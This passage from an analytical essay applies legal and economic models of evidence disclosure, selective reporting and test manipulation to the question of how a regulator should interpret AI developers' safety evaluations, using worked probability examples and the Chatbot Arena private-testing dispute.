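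US federal courts are more cautious about lost electronic records. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which took its present form in 2015, applies when a party loses electronic information it should have preserved for a lawsuit because it failed to take reasonable steps, and the information cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. The court must find that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information before it may presume that the information was unfavourable, tell a jury that it may or must presume so, dismiss the case, or enter a default judgment. Even gross negligence is not enough, because careless people also lose evidence that would have helped them.

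Bayes' rule supports part of this reasoning. If only accidents destroy records, and they affect safe and unsafe developers equally, a lost record has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the probability that a developer is safe. Suppose instead that accidents destroy the records of 5% of all developers, and that 20% of the remaining unsafe developers delete theirs. Records are then missing for 5% of safe developers and 24% of unsafe ones, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.21. A missing record would lower a 70% prior probability of safety to 33%, even if the evaluator can't prove that any particular developer deleted its records on purpose.

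A court that requires proof of intent ignores this information, partly because an adverse inference can decide the whole case. An evaluator deciding whether to approve a system doesn't have to establish misconduct, only judge how likely the system is to be safe, so it can take lost records into account before anyone has shown why they are missing. Penalties for deletion would reduce the 20%, which would make lost records less suspicious.

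### The burden of proof

The *standard of proof* is how sure a court must be before it decides for one side. Che and Severinov (2007), in *Lawyer Advising in Evidence Disclosure*, derive it from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be, using the same calculation that gives the running example its 90% threshold. They cite the legal scholar Richard Posner, who reports that judges associate "beyond reasonable doubt" with a probability of 75% to 90%. The *burden of proof* determines who loses if the evidence doesn't meet the standard.

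Demougin and Fluet (2007) show in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* why it can matter who bears this burden. In their example, a patient sues a doctor for negligence. Both have access to some basic evidence, and either may have a second file that would settle more of the question. The court doesn't know who has that file.

Suppose the court will find against a doctor who doesn't answer the basic evidence. A doctor with a favourable second file will produce it, so silence suggests that no such file exists, and the court is right to count it against the doctor. Now suppose the court will find for the silent doctor. The doctor has no reason to go to the trouble of producing a good file, so silence is little evidence of negligence, and the court is right not to count it against the doctor. Patients who have only basic evidence then don't bother to sue.

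Both outcomes are equilibria, and the same thing can happen in the running example. Suppose 95% of submitted systems are safe instead of 70%, conclusive results exist in 80% of cases, and disclosing a result costs a little.

| Treatment of silent developers | Probability of safety after silence | False approval rate | False rejection rate | Expected loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 95% | 100% | 0% | 0.45 |
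| Reject | 79% | 0% | 20% | 0.19 |

If the evaluator approves silent developers, nobody discloses anything. A silent system is then 95% likely to be safe, which is above the approval threshold, so approving seems reasonable. If the evaluator rejects silent developers, those with safe systems and test results disclose the results, and the probability that a remaining silent system is safe falls below the threshold. Each policy looks correct to an evaluator who has adopted it, but approving silent developers has more than twice the expected loss of rejecting them.

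Demougin and Fluet suggest two ways to reach the better outcome. A legislature or higher court can assign the burden of proof in advance, or the judge can announce during the case how they will rule if nobody produces more evidence. In their model, the announcement leads to the efficient outcome even if it isn't binding, provided the judge follows the usual rules of proof. An AI regulator could likewise announce that it will not approve a system without a report. That may be enough even without a binding commitment. Several studies that Rappoport cites find that when parties can hide evidence but not fake it, an evaluator does no better by committing to a rule than it does in its best equilibrium without commitment.

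Rejecting silent developers is not always better than approving them. If conclusive results exist in only 50% of cases, silent developers are still 90.5% likely to be safe when everyone with a good result discloses it. The evaluator's expected loss would be 0.475 from rejecting them and 0.45 from approving them, so the evaluator would be tempted to approve them.

Unlike the running example, Demougin and Fluet's model is meant to deter negligence, and it assumes that mistaken rulings matter only through their effect on how careful people are. The best rule is to hold the doctor liable whenever the evidence is more probable after careless treatment than after careful treatment, because this maximizes the gap between how often careless and careful doctors are held liable. The court ignores how common negligence is. An AI regulator that followed this rule would approve any system whose evidence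 had a likelihood ratio above 1. The 520 clean prompts, with a ratio of 1.30, would be enough, even though approving on that basis had an expected loss of 1.76 per case, so a rule that gives developers good incentives can still be a bad way to sort systems they have already built.

### Advice on what to disclose

Developers have lawyers who can tell them which results would help or hurt them. Che and Severinov (2017) model how much this advice distorts a judge's decisions. In their model, each side may or may not have seen a piece of evidence, which it can hide but not fake. Only the lawyers and the judge know how strong the case is under the law.

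Free legal advice doesn't change who wins if lawyers disclose all the favourable evidence and nothing else. When nobody discloses evidence, the judge rules according to whether the legal case is strong enough. A party without a lawyer sometimes withholds favourable evidence, but only when it would have won anyway, and sometimes discloses unfavourable evidence, but only when it would have lost anyway. The result also holds when there is only one party, so an AI developer wouldn't gain from such advice against a regulator who understood what was going on.

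Advice does matter in two cases. In the first, a lawyer has a reputation for leaving out favourable but unnecessary evidence. The judge then has less reason to treat the client's silence as a sign of bad evidence, so the client can hide bad evidence more easily and rulings get worse. In the 2007 version of the model, committing the judge to put the whole burden of proof on one party can reduce this harm.

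In the second case, legal advice is expensive. Parties with no evidence hire a lawyer to show that they have nothing to hide, buying what Che and Severinov call "the right to be silent without prejudice". Parties with very bad evidence also hire lawyers and often hide it. Those with moderately bad evidence decide a lawyer isn't worth the money and disclose the evidence. Higher fees therefore lead to more disclosure and more accurate rulings. This result depends on the judge being suspicious of anyone who has neither a lawyer nor evidence to show, and real judges may not be.

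### Experiments on silence

All these models assume that the evaluator knows how to interpret silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in the laboratory. A sender had private information and could reveal it or stay silent, and a receiver had to guess it. Senders revealed good information and withheld bad information. They predicted receivers' responses accurately on average, and how much they withheld was closely related to their predictions. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. A safety evaluator may rarely get such feedback, because nobody may ever find out whether a system it rejected was safe.

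Montero and Sheth repeated the experiment without feedback, with some changes, on 303 people at the University of Nottingham. In each of 30 rounds, a computer gave the sender a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could reveal it to two receivers or say nothing, but couldn't lie. Receivers earned more the closer their guess was to the true number, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high. With full unravelling, every sender with a number above 1 would reveal it, and receivers would treat silence as a 1.

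In one variation, receivers could discuss their guesses by computer chat. In another, the instructions described the numbers as restaurant hygiene ratings, which restaurants in England don't have to display.

| | Baseline | Chat | Hygiene ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who revealed a 1 | 8% | 7% | 3% |
| Senders who revealed a 2 | 27% | 33% | 32% |
| Senders who revealed a 3 | 63% | 69% | 63% |
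| Senders who revealed a 4 | 84% | 84% | 93% |
| Senders who revealed a 5 | 90% | 87% | 95% |
| Average hidden number | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.82 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.26 | 2.23 | 2.19 |

The receivers were slightly too trusting. In the baseline, they guessed 0.30 too high on average. They should have expected a 3 before seeing the sender's decision, so they lowered their guesses by about 70% as much as the senders' actual behaviour warranted. Neither chat nor the hygiene ratings significantly changed their guesses. In the chat version, the overestimate was no longer statistically significant after Montero and Sheth adjusted for the numbers the computer had drawn.

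Senders also didn't behave as the theory predicts. More than a third of those with a 3 in the baseline hid it, although receivers' guesses after silence averaged only 2.26. Senders hid so many middling numbers that a receiver who followed the theory and guessed 1 after every silence would have been too low by 0.96 on average, about three times the real receivers' error. An evaluator who treats every missing report as proof of the worst could make the same mistake.

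If an evaluator in the running example made only 70% of the right correction, it would estimate a silent developer's probability of safety at about 43% instead of 32% and would still reject. Errors of this size matter when the correct probability is just below the approval threshold. The subjects played for an average of £13, and professional evaluators might do better or worse.

A favourable public signal can make silence look less suspicious. *When Public Signals Backfire* (Chen and Jin, 2026) reports an experiment in which receivers saw a public signal related to the sender's private information. When the signal was favourable, receivers guessed that silent senders had higher values, and senders disclosed less. The signal could leave receivers knowing less than they would have without it. This loss was largest when the signal was moderately reliable, because receivers took it seriously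 although it was too inaccurate to replace the information that senders had stopped disclosing. Good scores on public benchmarks might similarly make a developer look less suspicious when it leaves out a safety test.

Most of these experiments give the sender one fact to reveal or hide. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* points out that real senders often have verifiable information about several attributes, so they can also choose which facts to reveal. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2024) found that some receivers also partly ignored how the sender had selected the evidence.

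## Results the evaluated party has chosen to show

A developer with both good and bad results can show only the good ones instead of staying silent, so the evaluator needs to know how the developer picked them.

### The best of several runs

AI systems often give different answers to the same question, so a system that fails a test may pass it on the next attempt. Suppose the developer in the running example can run the test *n* times and report a single pass. If the runs are independent, a safe system passes at least once with probability 1 − 0.05ⁿ and an unsafe one with probability 1 − 0.80ⁿ.

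| Runs | Safe systems with a pass to show | Unsafe systems with a pass to show | Likelihood ratio | Probability of safety | Expected loss from approving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 91.7% | 0.575 |
| 2 | 99.75% | 36% | 2.77 | 86.6% | 0.974 |
| 5 | almost 100% | 67.2% | 1.49 | 77.6% | 1.815 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 89.3% | 1.12 | 72.3% | 2.410 |

One extra run lowers the probability that the system is safe to below the 90% needed for approval. A developer with an unsafe system who keeps trying needs five runs on average to get a pass. An evaluator who knows about the extra runs will reject the system and lose 0.70 per case, but one who treats the pass as the result of a single run will lose much more.

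Usually the evaluator doesn't know *n*. Suppose some developers run the test ten times and the rest run it once, and the number of runs is unrelated to whether their systems are safe. Once more than about 7% of developers run it ten times, a reported pass no longer justifies approving anyone. Developers that passed on a single run are rejected along with the others, because they can't prove they ran the test only once.

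Reporting all five runs of the test solves the problem, although the same runs were almost worthless when the developer showed only one of them. With four passes and one failure, the likelihood ratio is 4.75⁴ × 0.0625 = 31.8, and the probability of safety is 98.7%. With three passes and two failures, that probability is only 49.4%. An evaluator who approves systems with at least four passes out of five has a false approval rate of 0.7%, a false rejection rate of 2.3% and an expected loss of 0.034.

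The calculation assumes that an unsafe system passes or fails each run by chance. Repeating the test won't help if a flaw in the software lets the same unsafe systems pass every time.

Selection also affects numerical scores, even if nobody hides anything. The model at the top of a league table was probably lucky as well as good, an effect statisticians call the *winner's curse*. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much this effect adds to the leader's score on 14 AI benchmarks. The corrections range from about 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points.

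### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented AI case concerns Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed LMArena and then Arena. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then uses a statistical method to score each model based on which models it beat and which beat it. The scores measure popularity rather than safety, but companies could choose which results to show, as they can with safety evaluations.

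Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. They found that a few companies had tested many unreleased versions of their models on the site and published a score only for the version they released. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, plus 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. In the first three months of 2025, Google tested 10 versions and academic laboratories tested none.

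Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to see what a company could gain by doing so. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes research in which removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed which model ranked first.

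The platform disputed much of this. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the two identical copies' scores were within each other's margin of error, which was roughly 20 points for each. But a company that picks its best result benefits from this error. With margins that wide, the best of two identical copies would score about 6 points above their true level on average, and the best of 27 about 21 points above it.

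The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. In one passage, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions; in another, they report about 50 points from testing 20. If scores follow a bell curve, the versions must differ more than twice as much in the first case as in the second. LMArena reasonably objects that Singh and colleagues chose this spread themselves. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in.

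LMArena also argues that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is good. This is partly right. If the versions really differ, the one with the highest score is probably better at winning votes, though it may not be better at anything else. Meta had customised the version of Llama 4 that did well on the site to appeal to human voters, according to a statement from the platform quoted by Willison (2025). *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. New votes correct for lucky scores, but not for a company choosing or customising a model to suit a particular test.

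In its first reply to the study, the platform said it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected that a company can use the private scores to decide which model to release. The public also never learns how the other versions did.

Calling the practice secret is not quite fair. A statement from April 2024, quoted by Willison (2024), said that companies could test unreleased models anonymously, but it didn't mention that they could test many versions at once. LMArena (2025) disclosed that in a policy published in September 2025.

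Arena has since changed some of its practices. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena introduced a "preliminary" label on 18 September 2025 for models that companies had tested anonymously before release. The label stays until the model has collected enough new votes. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a company that wants a score before its model's full release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. Once testing of a public model has begun, nobody can stop it or withhold the score.

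These changes deal with most of the luck, but companies can still choose which results to show. The latest policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, lets them test several unreleased versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version during testing. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score, including those of private versions. Arena also has a commercial reason to keep AI companies happy, since it sells them evaluations. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this business has reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

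### Choosing the test

Even a complete record is of limited use if the developer chose a test that unsafe systems often pass. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show in *Bayesian Persuasion* how much a party can gain by choosing the test. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to question and which forensic tests to order, but must report everything the investigation finds. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts anyone whose probability of guilt is at least 50%.

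An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. Each of these 60 people is 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts them all. She does this although she knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

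A developer can do the same in the running example. Its best test passes every safe system and 26% of unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 systems, 700 safe ones and about 78 unsafe ones pass, so a system that passes is 90% likely to be safe, which is just enough for approval.

| Test | Systems approved | False approval rate | False rejection rate | Expected loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test, reject everything | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.70 |
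| Honest baseline | 72.5% | 20% | 5% | 0.575 |
| Developer's best design | 77.8% | 26% | 0% | 0.70 |

The developer's test never fails a safe system, but only the developer benefits from it. After a pass, approving and rejecting have the same expected loss, so the evaluator would do just as well to reject every system without looking at the results.

In practice, a developer could move towards such a test by lowering the pass mark, giving red-teamers less time or choosing a lenient auditor. Few developers could hit 26% exactly, because they rarely know how often their tests miss unsafe systems. Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the prosecutor knows no more than the judge when designing the investigation. A developer that already knew its system was unsafe would want an even easier test, but its choice of test might reveal what it knew.

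The evaluator in this model interprets every result correctly, so better statistics wouldn't help. To do better, the evaluator has to influence the choice of test. An evaluator who doesn't realise how easy the test is can do worse than 0.70.

### Allowing for selection

If the evaluator can't prevent selection, it can try to correct for it. For a pass-or-fail test, it would use the likelihood ratio for the right number of runs. For a test with a numerical score, Di Tillio and colleagues have shown that a selected result can be more informative than a random one, depending on how the random error in the scores is distributed.

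Suppose scores follow a bell curve, and safe systems score higher on average than unsafe ones. Suppose also that one possible pass mark would pass 95% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones, as in the honest baseline. The evaluator now sees the score itself, so it can set the pass mark that minimises its expected loss.

| Score reported | Pass mark | False approval rate | False rejection rate | Expected loss per case |
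|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random score | Best for one score | 3.7% | 24.2% | 0.269 |
| Best of ten | Unchanged | 31.4% | almost 0% | 0.849 |
| Best of ten | Raised to allow for selection | 1.2% | 3.2% | 0.055 |

The best of ten scores varies less from system to system than a single score does, so it separates safe systems from unsafe ones more clearly. An evaluator who knows that there were ten runs and raises the pass mark does much better than with one random score, but one who doesn't know about the ten runs does worse than by rejecting every system.

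This doesn't work for every test. If very high scores sometimes occur by luck, the best of ten can vary more than a single score. In a pass-or-fail test, almost every system can show a pass with enough attempts, so a pass doesn't distinguish between them. For either kind of test, all ten scores would be more useful than the best one alone.

To correct for selection, an evaluator also needs to know which developers would show a given result. Bull and Watson (2018), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, explain how genuine evidence can mislead a rational jury that gets this wrong. Their example is a man accused of robbing a shop at 10 pm, who has a video of himself at a stadium 20 miles away at 9:20. He could have driven to the shop in time, but an innocent man is still more likely to have such a video than a guilty one. Bull and Watson call this the *face-value signal*.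 The jury also learns something from his decision to show the video, if it thinks guilty and innocent defendants would make different decisions. This is the *litigant-type signal*, and it can be stronger than the face-value signal.

Suppose 60% of safe developers and 40% of unsafe ones have a good score on a public benchmark, and developers know whether their own systems are safe. Before accounting for who chooses to show it, a good score has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of safety. The evaluator believes that every safe developer with a good score would show it, but only a third of the unsafe ones would. That raises the ratio to 4.5 and the probability of safety to 91.3%, so the evaluator approves. In fact, most safe developers think that boasting about a public benchmark makes them look as if they have nothing better, so only a third of those with a good score show it, while all the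 unsafe ones with a good score do. The correct ratio is therefore 0.5 and the probability of safety is 53.8%, so seeing the score should have made the evaluator less confident that the system was safe, not more.

This is not an equilibrium, because some of the beliefs are wrong. Bull and Watson argue that there is little reason to expect litigants and juries to have accurate beliefs about each other. In an earlier draft, Bull and Watson (2017) add that experienced judges and lawyers may do better. An AI regulator might too, if it dealt with the same few developers often enough.

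Strong evidence is safer to rely on, especially if the evaluator might learn the result anyway. If the evaluator had more than a 21% chance of learning the result of the honest test without the developer's help, showing a pass would improve the developer's standing whatever the evaluator believed about which developers show passes. Every developer with a pass would then show it, and the evaluator could use the ratio of 4.75. For the same to hold for the benchmark score, the chance would have to be above 67%.

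Bull and Watson conclude that a court should sometimes exclude weak evidence even though it is relevant. US courts can already do this when evidence is likely to mislead a jury. An AI evaluator could similarly exclude public benchmark scores. It would lose some information if its beliefs about developers were correct. But Bull and Watson judge rules by their worst possible outcome, and they find that weak evidence can do more harm when it misleads than good when it can be taken at face value.

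### Registering tests in advance

A developer that has to register each run before starting it can't hide how many runs there were. If the register lists five runs and the developer shows one pass, the evaluator can assume the other four failed, so the developer does best to show every pass.

Someone still has to make sure the register is complete. Arena can count every test on its own site, but a developer can run tests on its own computers without leaving any trace outside the company.

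Unregistered practice runs do little harm if an unsafe system passes only by luck. If it has a 20% chance of passing each run, then passing in private still leaves it with only a 20% chance of passing the registered run. But suppose instead that 20% of the versions of an unsafe system always pass, because of a quirk in how they handle the test's questions, and the rest always fail. The developer can try versions in private until one passes, then register a test of that version. That version is certain to pass again, so the registered result is no evidence of safety. New questions would help if the quirk affects only the old ones.

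Singh and colleagues propose publishing all results and limiting private testing, and suggest a maximum of three versions at a time. In the running example, a limit of three runs would not be enough by itself. A developer that published only its best result would report a pass for 48.8% of unsafe systems, and a system with a reported pass would be 82.7% likely to be safe, still below the threshold. Publishing all three results would solve the problem.

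Registration gives the evaluator a chance to object to a test before anyone knows the result, but it doesn't stop a developer from choosing an easy one. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, a prosecutor who chooses the investigation but must report everything it finds still gets twice as many convictions as there are guilty defendants.

### An opponent with its own access

A rival company or a campaign group may want the evaluator to reject the system and be willing to look for bad results. The economists Froeb and Kobayashi argued in 1996 that even a biased jury can reach the right verdict from selectively produced evidence. Kim (2016), in *Adversarial Bias, Litigation, and the Daubert Test*, cites them among those who suggest that competition between interested parties brings out the truth.

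A simple contest shows how this can happen. Suppose a system passes 80% of its runs and each run costs $10,000. The developer shows only passes, and an opponent shows only failures. The evaluator naively takes the share of passes among the results it sees as the probability that it should approve. Approval is worth $1.25 million to the developer, and rejection is worth the same to the opponent.

A pass costs the developer $12,500 on average, and a failure costs the opponent $50,000. In equilibrium, each side runs the test 20 times. The developer shows 16 passes and the opponent shows 4 failures, so 80% of the results the evaluator sees are passes, which is the true rate. A biased evaluator reaches the same answer. For example, if its bias towards the developer is equivalent to having already seen three passes, the developer saves money by producing only 13.

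The result is accurate only because the two sides have equal stakes and equal costs. If each run cost the opponent four times as much, 94% of the results the evaluator sees would be passes. If the opponent had only a tenth as much to gain, the figure would be 98%. A developer usually has far more money at stake in approval than its critics have in rejection, and it can test its own model more easily.

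Opponents can also mislead. Kim quotes a legal scholar's warning that if 99 of 100 experts agree, a trial with one expert on each side makes expert opinion look evenly split. In Kim's own model, parties are more likely to hire biased experts when the starting position favours them. An evaluator that rejects systems by default favours the opponent, so it should ask which good results the opponent left out.

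Suppose the developer in the running example reports the best of ten runs, and an opponent then runs the same test independently and reports a failure if it finds one. The evaluator approves only if the developer reports a pass and the opponent reports no failure.

| Opponent's runs | False approval rate | False rejection rate | Expected loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.9% | 5% | 0.517 |
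| 2 | 3.6% | 9.75% | 0.165 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 14.3% | 0.119 |
| 10 | almost 0% | 40.1% | 0.281 |

If an opponent tests the system even once, the developer's selected pass becomes useful again. But an opponent who keeps testing will eventually find a failure in many safe systems, so the evaluator needs a full record from the opponent as well.

Even when both sides have all the evidence, opposing experts may also disagree about what it means. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial Decision-Making*, model a court choosing between two interpretations. If the court can always tell which fits the evidence better, both sides have to offer the best interpretation, since any exaggeration loses. If the court makes mistakes, both sides exaggerate, and its decisions tend to favour the side with the more extreme and less likely interpretation. This bias disappears as the court gets better at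 comparing interpretations or sees more evidence.

The Chatbot Arena dispute shows what an opponent can and can't uncover. Several of the study's authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They learned about the private testing after asking the organisers why one of their own models was appearing less often than its rivals. They could then collect data and submit test models themselves, and LMArena had good reason to look for weaknesses in their simulation. But Singh and colleagues had no access to the scores of Meta's 27 private versions, and LMArena didn't provide them in its reply, so outsiders still couldn't work out how much Meta had gained.

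## Test results that could have been manipulated

However carefully a developer selects its results, they are at least genuine. A manipulated pass may have nothing to do with safety.

### How far to discount a pass

Suppose a developer in the running example can manipulate the test, perhaps by training an unsafe system to behave well on the kinds of questions in the test. This raises the system's chance of passing from 20% to 95%, the same as a safe system's. The *manipulation cost* is 0.3 times the value of approval. If approval is worth $500 million, manipulation costs the developer $150 million in staff time, damage to the product and the risk of getting caught. Developers know whether their own systems are safe, and those with safe systems don't manipulate the test because doing so wouldn't improve their chances.

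If a share *m* of unsafe developers manipulate, unsafe systems pass with probability 0.20 + 0.75*m*, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of:

likelihood ratio = 0.95 / (0.20 + 0.75*m*)

| Unsafe developers that manipulate | Unsafe systems that pass | Likelihood ratio | Probability of safety after a pass | Expected loss from approving every pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 4.75 | 91.7% | 0.575 |
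| 6.2% | 24.6% | 3.86 | 90.0% | 0.700 |
| 10% | 27.5% | 3.45 | 89.0% | 0.778 |
| 25% | 38.8% | 2.45 | 85.1% | 1.081 |
| 50% | 57.5% | 1.65 | 79.4% | 1.588 |
| 100% | 95% | 1.00 | 70.0% | 2.600 |

Even without manipulation, a pass justifies approval only by a narrow margin, so it stops doing so once about 6% of unsafe developers manipulate their results. Out of 1,000 developers, that is fewer than 19. More than 97% of the 739 passes would still be free of manipulation, but the evaluator couldn't rely on a pass.

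### Solving for the equilibrium

The share of developers that manipulate test results and the evaluator's response to a pass depend on each other. Finding the equilibrium takes four steps.

1. Suppose the evaluator approves every system that passes. Manipulation then raises an unsafe developer's chance of approval by 75 percentage points. That is worth 0.75 of the value of approval and costs only 0.3, so every unsafe developer manipulates. A pass now has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the evaluator should stop approving.
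2. Suppose the evaluator rejects every system. Manipulation gains nothing, so nobody does it. A pass now makes a system 91.7% likely to be safe, and the evaluator should start approving.
3. The evaluator must therefore approve some passes and reject others. If it approves a share *a* of them, manipulation adds 0.75*a* to an unsafe developer's chance of approval. If this is more than 0.3, every unsafe developer manipulates, and if it is less, none do. Neither can last, for the reasons in steps 1 and 2. So 0.75*a* = 0.3, and the evaluator approves 40% of passes.
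4. The evaluator will approve only some passes if approving and rejecting have the same expected loss, which happens when a pass makes a system exactly 90% likely to be safe. From the table, 6.2% of unsafe developers must be manipulating.

With this much manipulation, 24.6% of unsafe systems pass, and the evaluator approves 40% of those, or 9.9% of all unsafe systems. 95% of safe systems pass, and the evaluator also approves 40% of those, so it approves 38% of all safe systems and rejects the other 62%.

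| Situation | False approval rate | False rejection rate | Expected loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can manipulate, evaluator approves passes | 20% | 5% | 0.575 |
| All unsafe developers manipulate, evaluator still approves passes | 95% | 5% | 2.60 |
| Equilibrium | 9.9% | 62% | 0.70 |
| Evaluator rejects everything | 0% | 100% | 0.70 |

In equilibrium, the evaluator is indifferent between approving and rejecting a system that passes, so its loss is the same as if it rejected every system. The possibility of manipulation therefore removes all of the test's value to the evaluator, even though about 94% of unsafe developers don't manipulate.

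The false approval rate is half what it was when nobody could manipulate the results. A regulator that judged itself by how many unsafe systems it approved might think its test was working better.

Developers with safe systems bear about 92% of the losses across all 1,000 developers, because they cannot prove that they left the test alone. Their chance of approval drops from 95% to 38%, so each loses 0.57 of the value of approval. An honest developer with an unsafe system now has an 8% chance instead of 20%. One that manipulates has a 38% chance, but manipulating reduces its expected payoff by 0.3, to the same 0.08, so every unsafe developer loses 0.12. A safe developer would give up the ability to manipulate if it could show the evaluator that it had done so.

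A modest increase in the cost of manipulation helps these developers but not the evaluator. At a cost of 0.6, the evaluator approves 80% of passes and rejects only 24% of safe systems, but it also approves 19.7% of unsafe ones, so its expected loss is still 0.70. Manipulation stops being worthwhile, and the loss falls to 0.575, only when the cost reaches 0.75, through penalties or otherwise.

Random approval is a modelling device that represents the developer's uncertainty about whether a pass will be enough. This uncertainty may arise because some reviewers are stricter than others, or because the evaluator may notice something odd in a file and ask for another test. A developer that thinks it has a 40% chance of getting a pass accepted will make the same calculation whatever the reason. Likewise, the 6.2% could be the developers with the fewest scruples or the best opportunities.

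### When the evaluator can see through manipulation

Manipulation sometimes has no effect on a well-informed evaluator's decisions. Suppose every developer tunes its system to gain 10 points on a safety test. An evaluator who knows this subtracts 10 points from every score and makes the same decisions it would have made without the tuning. The developers have wasted their money, but none of them can stop without having its system judged 10 points too low. Economists call this *signal jamming* when the party doing it has no private information about its own quality. A standard example is an employee who works extra hours to seem talented when the employer expects every employee to do so.

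*Equilibrium Persuasion* (Cunningham and Moreno de Barreda, 2015) examines when this kind of discounting fails. Manipulation can't make a rational evaluator too optimistic on average. If the evaluator's response is proportional to its estimate, as when an insurer adjusts a premium to the expected risk, the average response doesn't change either. But if the evaluator has to approve or reject, its decision depends on whether its estimate clears a threshold. Manipulation can push more estimates over that threshold without changing their average.

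In one model, an admissions officer sets a cutoff on an exam. Candidates know their own ability and can raise their expected score with effort, but luck also affects the result. Those whose ability is near the cutoff try hardest, because a few extra points are most likely to make a difference for them. Expected scores therefore bunch just above the cutoff and thin out just below it. A candidate who scores exactly at the cutoff is more likely to have had a higher expected score and bad luck than a lower one and good luck, so the officer rationally gives such candidates some benefit of the doubt.

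In one example, candidates' abilities are spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, and the officer wants to admit everyone above zero, which is half of them. Once candidates manipulate their results, she would have to raise the cutoff from 0 to 1/6 to keep admitting half. In equilibrium she raises it only to 1/12 and admits 58.3%. If the cost of manipulation rises with the square of the number of points gained, the increase in admissions can't exceed 10 percentage points.

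The officer understands all of this and still ends up worse off than if nobody could manipulate their test results. Fixing a higher cutoff in advance would recover only part of her loss. The candidates don't necessarily gain as a group either, since in many versions of the model they spend exactly as much on manipulation as their extra admissions are worth.

Manipulation increases approvals in Cunningham and Moreno de Barreda's model, but in the running example it reduces them from 72.5% of all systems to 29.6%. The evaluator is worse off in both cases. The effects on approvals differ partly because the evaluator in the running example sees only a pass or a fail. It can't demand a higher score, so it has to turn away some of the systems that pass. Cunningham and Moreno de Barreda also assume that candidates' abilities are evenly spread and that luck is symmetric, so their result doesn't show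 that manipulation generally increases approvals.

Their model also suggests that setting different standards for different parties won't fully correct for unequal opportunities to manipulate. Suppose the officer sets a higher cutoff for candidates who can afford intensive coaching. They bunch more tightly around it, so she still admits more of them, and those she admits are less able on average than the admitted candidates without coaching. Cunningham and Moreno de Barreda point out that British students from private schools are more likely to get into leading universities but 5% less likely to earn a first-class degree there. This fits the model, though it could have other explanations. An AI evaluator that demanded higher scores from companies with more money to spend on tuning might face the same problem.

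### Evidence that costs the guilty more

Evidence can be useful even if it can be faked. Sanchirico (2001), in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, argues that its usefulness depends on whether it is harder to produce for someone who has done wrong. This is a form of *costly signalling*, in which an action reveals something because it is harder for some people than for others.

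In Sanchirico's example, complying with a regulation costs a firm $100,000. At a later hearing, the firm can present evidence of compliance, which costs $20,000 to produce if it has complied and $140,000 if it hasn't. The regulator announces a fine of $130,000 for any firm that doesn't present the evidence. A firm that has complied pays $20,000 to avoid the fine. A firm that hasn't complied pays the fine, because faking the evidence would cost more. Complying saves the firm $110,000 at the hearing, more than the $100,000 it costs, so the firm complies.

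As with the filing fee, evidence that costs every firm the same amount doesn't show which safety claims are true. If it cost $50, every firm would present it, and if it cost $1 million, none would.

If the regulator in the example raises the fine to $150,000, a firm that hasn't complied would fake the evidence. The regulator would then see the same evidence from every firm at the hearing and couldn't tell which had complied. But the regulation can still work, because faking the evidence still costs $120,000 more than producing it honestly, which makes complying worthwhile.

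The same is true of the running example. Suppose the evaluator approves every pass and all unsafe developers manipulate. A safe developer can expect 0.95 of the value of approval, and an unsafe one can expect 0.95 − 0.3 = 0.65. In the equilibrium, they can expect 0.38 and 0.08. The difference is 0.3 in both cases, so a developer that could make its system safe for less than 0.3 of the value of approval would do so in either. But this does little to help an evaluator who has to judge systems that developers have already built, when 300 out of 1,000 are unsafe and nearly all of them pass.

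Sanchirico assumes that the regulator can stick to the fines it has announced. He also argues that laws against perjury don't explain why courts can trust evidence, since proving perjury takes more evidence.

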